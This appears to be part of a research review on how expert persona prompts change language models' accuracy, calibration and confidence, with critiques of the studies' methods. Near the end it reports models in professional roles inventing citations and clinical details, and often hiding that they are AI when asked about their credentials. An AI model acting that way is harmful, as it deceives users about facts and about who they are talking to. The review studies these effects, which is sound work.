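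| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Every model did worse with a persona, and matching the persona to the subject helped only two of the five models. The matching was incomplete, because Hu and colleagues had no expert personas for two of MMLU's four subject groups (social sciences and "other") and used the "helpful assistant" persona for both.

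Llama-3.1-8B probably still had access to its knowledge under that persona. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.0% on "other" subjects, but from 77.3% to 21.8% on social sciences, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A description of a helpful assistant is unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of economics and leave most of its knowledge of business intact.

The scoring method is a more likely cause. Hu and colleagues showed the models five solved examples, computed the probability of each answer letter for the new question, and counted the most probable letter as the answer rather than having the models write one out. Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much the preceding text can change such probabilities when the answer stays the same. A persona that tilted a model toward one letter would lower its score without affecting its knowledge.

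### The grid of personas and tasks

Hu and colleagues also tested the personas on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, where another model grades each response from 1 to 10. Their results form a grid with a row for each persona and a column for each category, and each cell gives the change in score from the no-persona baseline. Cells on the diagonal pair an expert with its own category, such as the mathematician on math, and the other cells are mismatches, such as the mathematician on writing. This is one of the few experiments to test every role in every field.

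For Qwen2.5-7B, most personas lowered the overall score, although expert personas generally did better in their own category than a random persona did. Even a matched persona could lead to a wrong answer. With no persona, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but it got the answer wrong when given the persona of a mathematician.

By contrast, almost every persona raised the two reasoning-distilled models' scores on reasoning, coding and STEM questions, regardless of the persona's field, so a writer persona could help with code. Hu and colleagues point out that these three subjects dominated the models' distillation data. They believe that any long, structured prompt triggers the step-by-step reasoning the models learned from that data, and that the expert's identity hardly matters.

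The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each category has only ten questions, and the baseline coding scores have standard errors above one point (5.7 ± 1.1 and 5.1 ± 1.2 for the two models). Those baselines were also low, so scores had plenty of room to rise by chance. On MMLU, where questions have correct answers, personas lowered both models' accuracy, one by about 18 points.

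If the explanation is right, a cardiologist role could improve a model's answers in an unrelated field simply by adding text to the prompt, and a rise in confidence there would be partly justified. Studies of spillover would need an equally long prompt with no expertise in it to separate the effect of the added text from the effect of the role.

### Why the two studies disagree

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles were mostly harmless, but Hu and colleagues found that they consistently reduced MMLU accuracy. Differences between the models may partly explain this, since Hu and colleagues tested none of the 70-billion-parameter models that handled personas best. They also found larger losses in models whose training put more weight on system prompts, including Llama-3.1-8B, the worst affected of the instruction-tuned models.

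Prompt length does not fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used single-sentence personas, but the shortest personas in the other study were no longer and still lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

The benchmark is not the cause either. Zheng and colleagues also used MMLU with one-line roles, and Qwen2.5-7B was insensitive to all 162 of them. A loss of 3.6 points would probably have shown up in their sample of 2,410 questions. The main remaining explanation is the scoring. Luz de Araujo and colleagues let the models write a response and then extracted the answer from it. This is closer to what a user sees, so their results are the better guide to ordinary use.

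Neither study measured confidence. Hu and colleagues computed the probability of every answer option, which is enough to calculate token-probability confidence on a multiple-choice test, but they reported only accuracy. Still, if Llama-3.1-8B's confidence stayed constant, its average accuracy loss across the 12 personas would widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by 19 points.

### Results from 2026

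The models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Kassis tested a newer one, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks, using 100 profiles from a collection of 503. Each profile describes how a particular scientist or engineer works. The typical one is about 2,500 words, some 30 times the length of the longest personas in Hu and colleagues' study.

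The experiment tested each question under five system prompts: the baseline "You are a helpful assistant", a profile of the matching profession, that profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigor, and a profile of similar length from an unrelated profession. For questions about the heart, for example, the matching profile was a cardiologist's and the unrelated one was an earthquake engineer's.

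Kassis reports how the matched profile compared with each alternative. Subtracting those figures gives the position of every prompt relative to the baseline.

| System prompt | Accuracy relative to baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| General guide to rigor | +0.3 |
| One-sentence matched role | −0.1 |
| Full profile, unrelated profession | −0.3 |
| Full profile, matched profession | −0.6 |

The 95% interval for the matched profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, so its effect on accuracy is not clearly different from zero. Mismatched personas, including the earthquake engineer, were about as accurate as matched ones. The most direct available estimate of the accuracy term in the spillover formula is therefore close to zero.

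Kassis works for the company that publishes the profiles, which makes the null result more credible, since the company would presumably have preferred a gain. But the experiment used only one model, at a low reasoning setting. The prompts also didn't ask for confidence, which would have been useful to record because the profiles include advice on expressing uncertainty, and the bioinformatician's profile calls for "calibrated uncertainty" in its opening paragraph.

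In longer tasks, the model solved fewer problems with the profiles. It solved 46.7% of 60 bioinformatics problems that required analyzing data with software tools, compared with 56.7% without the profile. Most of the gap came from runs that hit a token or time limit, since the model had to process the long profile again at every turn. Among first-round attempts that finished, the success rates were almost identical.

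Other recent findings are mostly similar. Kassis cites a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues that found no consistent benefit from expert personas when six models answered two sets of difficult questions. Ji and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, describe the effects on accuracy as small, uneven and hard to predict.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), is the main exception. They told 20 models, most of them older, to think step by step as an expert in a suitable role, and report gains of up to 44 points over prompts with no role. They also found that unconventional roles reduced performance, which would mean the match between role and task matters.

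The 44-point gain is weak evidence that a role improves reasoning. Gemma3-12B's accuracy on five-option algebra problems rose from 23% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt to 67% with a role. The lower figure is barely above the 20% expected from guessing, yet the same model solved about 85% of grade-school math problems without a role. Scoring uses the first text in a reply that fits the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so the role may have changed the layout of the replies more than the quality of the reasoning.

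Khan and colleagues also chose the role for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by testing all eight candidates on a smaller model with the same benchmarks, which favors the role condition. Accuracy fell sharply in some cases, with Phi4-14B dropping from 73% to 40% on a set of commonsense science questions. The results are better evidence that a role can disrupt or repair the format of an answer than that it adds expertise.

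### Whether models ignore a mismatched role

Accuracy might stay the same under a mismatched role because the model stops using the role once the subject changes. If so, there would be little reason to expect confidence to change either.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found evidence against this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models the same questions, drawn from all of the roles' fields, in each of six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal activity under the default prompt from its activity in the role. The average difference is a "role vector", which summarizes what the role changes inside the model.

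On questions outside a role's field, the role showed only subtly in the answers. The model still represented the role internally, even when, for example, a lawyer was asked about something unrelated to law. Vectors computed from out-of-field questions resembled the same role's in-field vectors more than those of other roles.

This may overstate the effect of a one-line role, because the prompts described habits that each occupation should show in any field, and the vectors used only answers in which a judge had found clear enough signs of the role. Still, a role that remains active inside the model on unrelated questions could affect the model's stated confidence, even when it doesn't change the number of right answers.

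## Experiments on confidence under an expert role

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model an expert role, asks it questions from an unrelated field and records the confidence it states. Three studies come close. The first records stated confidence but only asks each expert role about its own subject. The second gives models the role of an emergency clinician and tests them on routine cases, but it measures confidence from token probabilities. The third tests mostly non-medical roles, but on only 20 medical statements.

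### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues modeled their study on a 2008 paper by Don Moore and Paul Healy, who found that people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. Xu's team tested three models from 2024 (Llama-3-70B, Claude-3-Sonnet and GPT-4o) on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice set written by people who hold or are working toward a PhD.

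Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE) measures a model's confidence and collects its answers in separate prompts. One prompt gives the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, with no explanation. The other gives it the same questions and asks only for the option letters. If a model predicts seven correct answers and gets five, its confidence is 70%, its accuracy is 50%, and the confidence gap is 20 percentage points.

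Xu and colleagues suspected that answering questions interferes with judging confidence, so that a model falls back on a standard high number. To test this, they compared AFCE with several other methods. The two most relevant here are asking for a confidence figure with each answer, and asking for ten answers and a predicted score in the same reply. The table shows ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

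| Model | Confidence with each answer | Predicted score with answers | Predicted score without answers (AFCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages differ from the printed ones for Claude-3 and GPT-4o because the paper swapped the two models' averages, as its subject-by-subject figures show. The text therefore reports that AFCE cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% relative to the first method, but that figure is for Claude-3. The cut for GPT-4o is about 43%.

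The middle column helps separate the effects of two changes that AFCE makes at once. For GPT-4o, about half the improvement came from predicting a score out of ten, and the rest from leaving out the answers. For Claude-3, predicting a score made calibration worse unless the answers were also left out.

AFCE also made GPT-4o's confidence follow difficulty more closely. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 56 points between high-school biology and expert chemistry. Its predicted score fell by 30 points when it answered the questions in the same reply, and by 48 points when it didn't. The other two models' confidence changed comparatively little.

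The method worsens calibration on easy questions. On college biology, where Llama-3 and Claude-3 got about 90% right, AFCE made them underconfident and raised their ECE from 1.4 and 4.2 points to 17.1. Xu and colleagues don't know why separating the two steps has this effect.

On 100 short, open-ended factual questions, GPT-4o's mean confidence fell from 87% to 25% in the AFCE condition. The paper reports 36% accuracy and an ECE of 6 points in that condition. These figures can't all be right, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which would be 11 points.

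AFCE helps in a study of roles because it eases the ceiling problem on hard questions. With AFCE, GPT-4o's estimate of its own accuracy on expert chemistry questions was only 51%. But the ceiling remains on easy questions. The estimate for high-school biology was 99.4%, so no role could have raised it by more than 0.6 points.

AFCE also produces only one confidence figure for every ten questions, so researchers can't tell which answers the model doubted or compute AUROC over individual answers. The accuracies reported for expert biology are all multiples of one-seventieth, which suggests 70 questions and therefore seven confidence figures per model. Because the model predicts its score without writing out answers, the method would also miss any effect the role has on confidence through the answers themselves, for example if the role prompts assured prose that the model then rates highly.

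### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

Xu and colleagues used AFCE to compare three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman in it, and a randomly chosen person. They scored each role against the model's estimate for itself:

overplacement = (conf_role − acc_role) − (conf_self − acc_self)

A positive overplacement score here means that the model placed the role too high relative to itself. This reverses the usual meaning in psychology, where overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others.

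As a baseline, GPT-4o with no role predicted a score of 51.1% on expert chemistry and scored 37.8%, a gap of 13.3 points. Suppose it predicted 80% for the expert and scored 38% in that role (invented figures). The gap would then be 42 points and the overplacement score 28.7. Nearly all of that score would come from the higher prediction, because accuracy barely changed.

All three models scored above zero as the expert and below zero as the layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same in every role. As the randomly chosen person, Llama-3 and GPT-4o scored well below zero, and Claude-3 scored close to zero.

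These results can't show spillover because the expert role always matched the subject of the questions. The physics expert never answered biology questions, although the materials for that test already existed. A model that grew more confident only within the role's field would have produced the same results as one that grew more confident about everything.

### Whose confidence was it?

A more basic problem is that the model was given the role when it answered questions but not when it estimated confidence. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for answering questions uses "You are a" followed by the role's name. For the confidence estimate, the model instead read about a person called A, "an expert" in the subject, and estimated how many questions A could answer correctly.

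The model was forecasting another person's score, and Xu and colleagues compared that forecast with the accuracy of the model's own answers. The main text describes a somewhat different setup, in which a model adopts a persona and then estimates its own confidence. A high forecast for A could be sensible, since experts in physics do know more physics than laymen, and it wouldn't mean that the model had misjudged its own ability.

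The positive score for experts may therefore reflect a reasonable belief about experts that was compared with the wrong standard. The same applies to the layman. A real layman would do badly on graduate-level chemistry, and the forecast looks too low only because the model kept using its own knowledge while playing the layman.

The change from "you" to "A" could also matter in itself. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that rewording the confidence question shifts stated confidence, and this study words the self-estimate and the role estimates differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a relevant bias in six open-weight models, whose confidence was up to 26% higher in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

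If a similar bias affects forecasts, it would lower the estimate for anyone called A. That could explain part of the low scores for the randomly chosen person, but not the high scores for the expert, which go in the opposite direction. The parallel is loose, however, because the models in the AFCE experiment gave their estimates without being shown an answer.

The comparison among the three roles is more reliable. The expert, the layman and the random person all appeared in the same third-person question, so differences in wording can't explain the order in which the models ranked them. The experiment shows that the label "expert" raises a model's forecast for a set of questions far more than it changes the model's answers to them. It doesn't show whether a model told "You are an expert" would report more confidence in its own answers.

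The difference could be decisive for spillover. A model asked how many tax questions a cardiologist could answer would probably give a low number, because cardiologists don't study tax. That result would appear to support the portrayal prediction. The same model might respond quite differently if it were addressed as a cardiologist and asked how sure it is of its own answer to a home-office tax question.

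### Personas that claim no expertise

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues addressed the confidence question to the model in its role. They assigned it personas that each combined one of four racial or ethnic groups, one of three genders and one of four age groups, and asked how many of the ten questions "you" could answer.

Llama-3 and Claude-3 were underconfident in every persona tested, while GPT-4o was fairly balanced between overconfidence and underconfidence. The two underconfident models gave lower confidence estimates in female roles than in male ones. Accuracy changed little across personas, so most of the variation came from the confidence estimates.

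The results on race are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. According to the introduction, models were more confident in Asian roles than in others. But according to the results section, Llama-3 was more underconfident in those roles, and the conclusion describes most models in much the same way.

None of these personas is described as knowing anything about physics or biology. A description of a person can therefore lower a model's stated confidence across several subjects without giving it any reason to doubt its answers. Compared with the expert result, this is better evidence that a role can change stated confidence without a matching change in accuracy, although here the confidence fell.

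It also complicates the no-role baseline, as names and favorite colors did in the accuracy experiments. If telling the model it is a person lowered its confidence by eight points and telling it that it is a specialist raised it by eight, the effects would cancel out and its confidence would match the baseline. A role such as "You are a person" would help separate the two effects.

### Emergency clinicians in routine care

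Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, came closest to testing a role outside its usual setting. They gave five medical language models one-sentence roles, including emergency department physician and emergency department nurse. Four of the models belong to the HuatuoGPT-o1 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifth was MedGemma-27B. The controls were "a helpful assistant" and no persona.

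Each model judged whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or get emergency care. The emergency set contained 1,466 patients seen at a hospital for a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The routine set contained 201 less urgent cases described by their symptoms.

On the emergency cases, the emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 points and lowered ECE by about 20 points. On the routine cases, accuracy fell by about 10 points and calibration got worse. The abstract describes the losses in primary care as comparable to the gains, but the accuracy loss reported in the results section is about half the gain.

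The 20-point gain is probably the upper end of the range. The abstract gives the gain as "up to" 20 points, and the results section describes the net improvement over all cases as modest. If a 20-point gain on 1,466 cases and a 10-point loss on 201 were typical, the pooled gain would be about 16 points, which is too large to call modest.

The roles may have made the models quicker to call something an emergency, which would explain the pattern more simply than expertise that helps in its own field and misleads outside it. Abdullahi and colleagues measured how often each model chose the emergency label, regardless of the right answer, and medical roles raised that share by as much as 21 percentage points.

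In an invented example, a model with no role sends 60 of 100 true emergencies to emergency care, along with 5 of 100 routine patients, and sorts the other routine patients correctly. In the physician role, it sends 80 of the emergencies and 15 of the routine patients. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on emergencies and falls from 95% to 85% on routine patients. The model has only lowered its threshold for sending patients to emergency care, and is no better or worse at telling the two groups apart.

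The study also tests a domain that is at most adjacent to the persona's own, since routine care is still medicine and emergency physicians are trained in much of it. Abdullahi and colleagues cite a study of emergency department patients as their source for the routine cases, so "routine" may describe the urgency of the cases more than where they arose.

The researchers didn't test a family doctor role, which would have shown whether the loss came from the emergency role or from any medical role. They also didn't test an accountant or an engineer. The accuracy experiments with unrelated experts mostly found very small effects. The shifts here may be larger because the role can favor one of the answers in this task.

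### Why worse calibration need not mean higher confidence

Abdullahi and colleagues reported worse calibration on the routine cases, measured by expected calibration error (ECE). This doesn't show that the models became more confident, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It can also rise when accuracy falls, even if confidence stays the same.

The table gives two invented examples of a role lowering accuracy by 10 points and raising ECE by 10 points. For simplicity, all the answers in each case have the same confidence, so ECE equals the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

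| Invented case | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 80 | 75 | +5 | 5 | baseline |
| Role lowers accuracy only | 80 | 65 | +15 | 15 | +10 |
| Role lowers accuracy and confidence | 50 | 65 | −15 | 15 | −20 |

In the second row, the wider gap comes entirely from lower accuracy. In the third row, the role has made the model underconfident, which is the reverse of spillover. Accuracy and ECE alone can't distinguish the two cases.

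The emergency results weakly suggest that the roles changed the models' choices but left their confidence roughly where it was. If a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence doesn't change, each point of added accuracy lowers ECE by one point. The largest changes fit this pattern, with accuracy rising by about 20 points and ECE falling by about 20. The evidence is weak because both figures are approximate and may not come from the same model.

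Another difficulty is how Abdullahi and colleagues measured confidence. They computed the probability of each of the three labels and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, without having the models state their confidence. Kim and Kang's finding that the preceding text can shift such scores applies here too.

The most probable label also didn't always match the one the model wrote. Abdullahi and colleagues found that on routine cases, the medical roles cut agreement between the two by about 20 points in some of the smaller models. Where the two differ, the highest probability belongs to an answer the user never sees, so a high probability on "stay home" is no use to a patient who reads "seek emergency care".

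### Bold and cautious physicians

If the manner prediction is right, a bolder expert should be more confident than a plain one. Abdullahi and colleagues created bold and cautious versions of the emergency physician, but they examined how these styles affected urgency labels and errors, not confidence.

The cautious and bold styles didn't have the effects their names suggest. HuatuoGPT-72B chose the emergency label for 72% of cases as the cautious physician and 69% as the bold one, while MedGemma chose it for 85% as the cautious physician and 87% as the bold one. In three of the five models, both styles made the emergency label slightly more common than the plain physician role did.

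Errors varied just as much. The study divides the number of patients sent to care that was too urgent by the number sent to care that wasn't urgent enough. For HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious style raised this ratio from 0.01 to 0.14, so the model still underestimated urgency about seven times as often as it overestimated it. For MedGemma, the bold style raised the ratio from 0.53 to 0.73.

Part of the trouble may be that "cautious" is ambiguous in triage. A cautious doctor might send more patients to the emergency department to be safe, or might hesitate to call a case an emergency without firm evidence. Stated confidence is less ambiguous, since a cautious expert should report less of it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that naming a style in a prompt will shift a model's behavior in the expected direction.

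### How clinicians rated the answers

Abdullahi and colleagues also collected answers to 466 patient questions designed to elicit unsafe advice. Three language models ranked the answers, and on average they ranked those given in medical roles higher for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy, though they agreed poorly with one another on individual cases. Among the exceptions, HuatuoGPT-70B scored lower on factual accuracy as an emergency nurse than as a helpful assistant on questions about misdiagnosis and health misinformation.

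Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that roles may trigger overconfidence in such cases. This is a conjecture, because the safety test did not measure confidence.

Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced them. Two were attending physicians with more than ten years of practice, and one had recently graduated. They judged 50 pairs for safety and 50 for the quality of the reasoning behind a triage decision, and they rated their confidence in each judgment.

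On safety, when the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they chose the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but this was based on only 16 cases. On reasoning, the corresponding preference for medical roles was 59.2%, and the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses.

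Abdullahi and colleagues take these ratings as support for the language-model judges, but their sampling makes that doubtful. For each task, they picked 25 pairs in which all the judges had preferred a medical role and 25 in which they had preferred a non-medical one. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical answer half the time. The actual rate of 77.5% suggests that the clinicians often disagreed with the judges when the judges preferred the non-medical role, unless most of the clinicians' confident ratings fell on pairs in which the judges preferred the medical one.

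The ratings suggest that a medical role can make safety advice more appealing to doctors who don't know the model was given a role. They don't show whether the model was more confident or whether the preferred answers were more often correct.

### Mostly non-medical roles on medical statements

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, came closest to pairing experts with an outside field, although they were studying how opinions spread among language models that see a summary of one another's views. Before any exchange, they recorded each model's judgment of 20 statements about drugs, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". Half of the statements were true. The model could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "neither", and its confidence was the probability it gave to its choice.

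Llama-3.1-8B judged the statements in a single role, labeled "LLM", in one condition and in 16 roles, including "LLM", in another. Two of the 16 roles were medical, a clinical physician and a biomedical researcher. The others included a chemist, a mathematician, a financial analyst, a cybersecurity analyst, a storyteller and an online friend. The figures below are percentages or percentage points.

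| Role | Judgments | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LLM" only | 20 | 81 | 70 | 11 | 22 |
| All 16 roles | 320 | 83 | 64 | 19 | 19 |

The confidence gap is 8 points wider with the mixed roles. Two of those points come from higher confidence and six from lower accuracy. Taken at face value, the spillover is small, and most of it needs to be fixed by improving the answers.

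The evidence is weak. With 20 statements, one changed answer moves accuracy by five points, so the six-point difference amounts to little more than one changed answer. The 320 judgments are not fully independent, because every role used the same 20 statements. Savcisens and colleagues had also chosen the statements partly to bring out disagreement with a medical model, so they aren't typical medical questions.

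ECE fell from 22 to 19 points even though the gap grew. The fall is more likely to be noise than a sign that the mixed roles improved calibration, because dividing 20 judgments among ten confidence groups leaves about two in each. Savcisens and colleagues also call the first ECE figure noisy.

Another part of the experiment replaced most copies of the general model with versions trained further in fields such as chemistry, finance and mathematics. In some groups the roles matched this training, so the chemistry model played a chemist, and in others they were assigned at random. Mean confidence was 72% and accuracy 60% in both cases. The matched roles fit the models' training but not necessarily the questions, since a chemist judging a drug's medical use is still working outside chemistry. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that matching a role to a model's training raises the model's confidence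 in other fields.

The published averages combine the physician with the storyteller and the mathematician, so they can't show whether non-medical experts became more confident than the rest. Savcisens and colleagues have released their simulation data, and a breakdown by role might show this for this one small model without a new experiment.

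## What expert roles change in open-ended answers

Most users never see a confidence number, so they have to judge how sure a model is from the tone, detail and caveats of its answer, and from whether it answers at all. An expert role could change any of these and make the model look more certain outside that role's field, even if the confidence number it gave on request stayed the same.

### Deeper answers that follow fewer instructions

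Ji and colleagues started from logs in which real users had assigned a role and then set a task. They wrote each request in two versions, with and without the role, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. Each of the eight models produced about 2,680 conversations, counting both versions.

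A program checked whether each answer followed the rules. For the other measures, a judge model (the largest Qwen3.5) completed a yes-or-no checklist for each answer, and the share of items passed became a score from 1 to 5. Answers score higher on expert depth if they set sensible priorities, weigh trade-offs and address edge cases. They score lower on non-fabrication if they include unsupported statistics, citations, named institutions or other concrete details. The table shows how adding the role changed each measure, in percentage points.

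| Model | Expert depth | Instructions followed | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | −24.5 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | −27.0 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | −27.1 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 | −0.84 |

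For the two judged measures, the paper divides the change in score by five to get percentage points. A scale from 1 to 5 is only four units wide, so the changes are a quarter larger than reported. With that correction, the largest fall in non-fabrication would be about 3 percentage points.

Expert depth rose clearly in six models. Llama's gain could be noise, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't change. Part of the rise comes from longer answers. In the Qwen models, the average gain of 0.97 on the five-point scale shrank to 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length. The gain also depended on the judge. For 200 pairs written by the largest Qwen model, it was 0.35 when that model judged its own answers and 0.05 when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them.

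The loss in instruction following doesn't depend on a judge, and it appeared in all eight models. In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. In the analyst role, it also added an introduction and an explanation, which noted that the pattern had no commas, but the full response contained four.

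Hu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With long expert personas, scores on the open-ended MT-Bench questions rose in five of eight categories, with the largest gain in extraction (+0.65 on a ten-point scale). They credit better attention to format and intent. But a model graded those answers, and it can reward an answer for looking well organized even when a program would fail it for breaking a word limit. They attribute the gain on STEM questions (+0.60) to structure that suits the judge's expectations, not to added facts.

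Users presumably chose most of the roles in the logs to suit the task, so the averages are weak evidence about mismatched roles. In one published example, though, the role and the task came from different fields. A user wanted Python code to detect and predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, it chose more specific statistical methods. It also advised caution with fluids in brain-injury patients, because of the risk of swelling, and suggested considering drugs that raise blood pressure first. This medical advice may well be sound, but being a data scientist doesn't qualify someone to give it. The expert-depth score for this task rose from 1.0 without the role to 4.2 with it.

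### Details without support

According to the abstract, roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity", but the effect in the table is smaller than that wording suggests. Non-fabrication fell by at most 2.45 points, and in GPT-5.4 it rose by 0.91. The fall was statistically significant in five models, and two showed no clear change. Average scores were between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 without a role and between 4.5 and 4.9 with one.

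A second measure, side-by-side comparison, is less favorable to roles. In the six models with such comparisons, the judge preferred the answer with the role on non-fabrication only 22% to 36% of the time. Side-by-side comparison can detect differences too small to move an average much, so the effect is fairly consistent in direction but modest in size.

Length seems to be the cause, since the fall disappeared among Qwen answers of similar length. Roles made answers longer, which left more room for an unsourced statistic. The effect can still do harm, because the user reads the longer answer.

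Neither measure checks whether claims are true, because the judge looked nothing up. A correct statistic fails if the answer gives no support for it, and a general claim with no specifics passes even if it is false. The study also scored domain correctness separately, but whether roles raised or lowered that score depended on the judge. On the 200 re-scored pairs, the Qwen and Gemini judges scored answers with a role slightly higher, and the GPT and Claude judges scored them slightly lower. It is therefore still unclear whether answers with a role are wrong more often.

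Individual failures can be much worse than the averages. A user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused to cite images that didn't exist. When assigned the role of a medical researcher, it reported scan findings with exact angles, and in later turns it added a journal reference and the signature of a hospital's chief of orthotic engineering. Its expert-depth score rose from 1 to 5, and its non-fabrication score fell from 5 to 2.6.

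Those details make the answer sound sure without using words like "certainly", so a study that measured assertiveness by counting such words would miss their effect.

### More caveats, at least sometimes

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question in four conditions, including one with no role and one with a single line such as "You are an expert economist". In the other two, software chose a prewritten role from a library of 38, by text similarity alone in one and with a second model making the final choice in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 with the conditions hidden.

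| Condition | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 |
| One-line expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 |
| Role chosen with a second model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 |

The role chosen with a second model raised depth the most, from 3.64 to 3.92, and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. A one-line role, which is what most people type, raised depth about two-thirds as much and lowered clarity half as much. Accuracy hardly changed in any condition. This agrees with the multiple-choice experiments, although accuracy here is the judge's opinion rather than a score against an answer key.

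Text similarity alone often picked a role that was close to the question's subject but not quite right. Answers given with these roles still scored well above the no-role answers for depth, but slightly below them for accuracy. This is only a hint that a role from an adjacent domain also makes answers look more expert, because Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the role was wrong.

They read the longer answers, which came from the two library conditions, and found that these often contained extra caveats as well as more jargon and more structured advice. This is evidence against the idea that an expert role simply makes a model bolder. But they didn't count the caveats, and the safety scores suggest that the effect depends on the prompt, since safety rose with the library roles and fell slightly with the one-line role. The results also come from only one answering model and one judge,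 which may simply give higher scores to long, professional-sounding prose.

People hedge for reasons besides doubt. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they hedge more when the consequences are serious, as with financial decisions, and when speaking to someone of higher status. Hedging also protects their credibility if they turn out to be wrong. An expert role could therefore make a model hedge less or more, since a renowned physician has little reason to defer to a patient but a lot to lose from a confident mistake.

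The manner prediction was based on the assumption that experts sound sure of themselves. If their manner also includes caveats, a model in a cardiologist role might add "check with a professional" to a tax answer while stating the answer just as firmly. Cautious wording also doesn't guarantee cautious judgment. In the triage study by Abdullahi and colleagues, language-model judges rated the cautious physician's answers as safer than the bold one's, even though the two labels didn't reliably shift triage decisions in the expected direction.

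The effect of a role also depends on the kind of question. On the 850 questions that asked for advice, the average score over all measures rose from 4.38 without a role to 4.40 with the role chosen by the second model. On the 284 that asked for an explanation, it fell from 4.44 to 4.32. A developer who puts a role in the system prompt will get both kinds of question, and a role that suits advice may only make explanations harder to read.

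### Claimed credentials

A model can also sound authoritative by describing how it came to know things. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models four questions, beginning with "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" Each model answered the questions 50 times in each of four professional roles and under each of two neutral prompts, for a total of 19,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged that it came from an AI.

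Under the neutral prompts, at least 99.8% of answers did so. In the professional roles, the average was 36.2%.

| Role | Disclosure on the first question | Disclosure over all four |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The three lowest first-question rates are too small to distinguish from judging errors. In a sample Diep labeled by hand, the judge reported disclosure in 7 of the 87 answers where Diep saw none.

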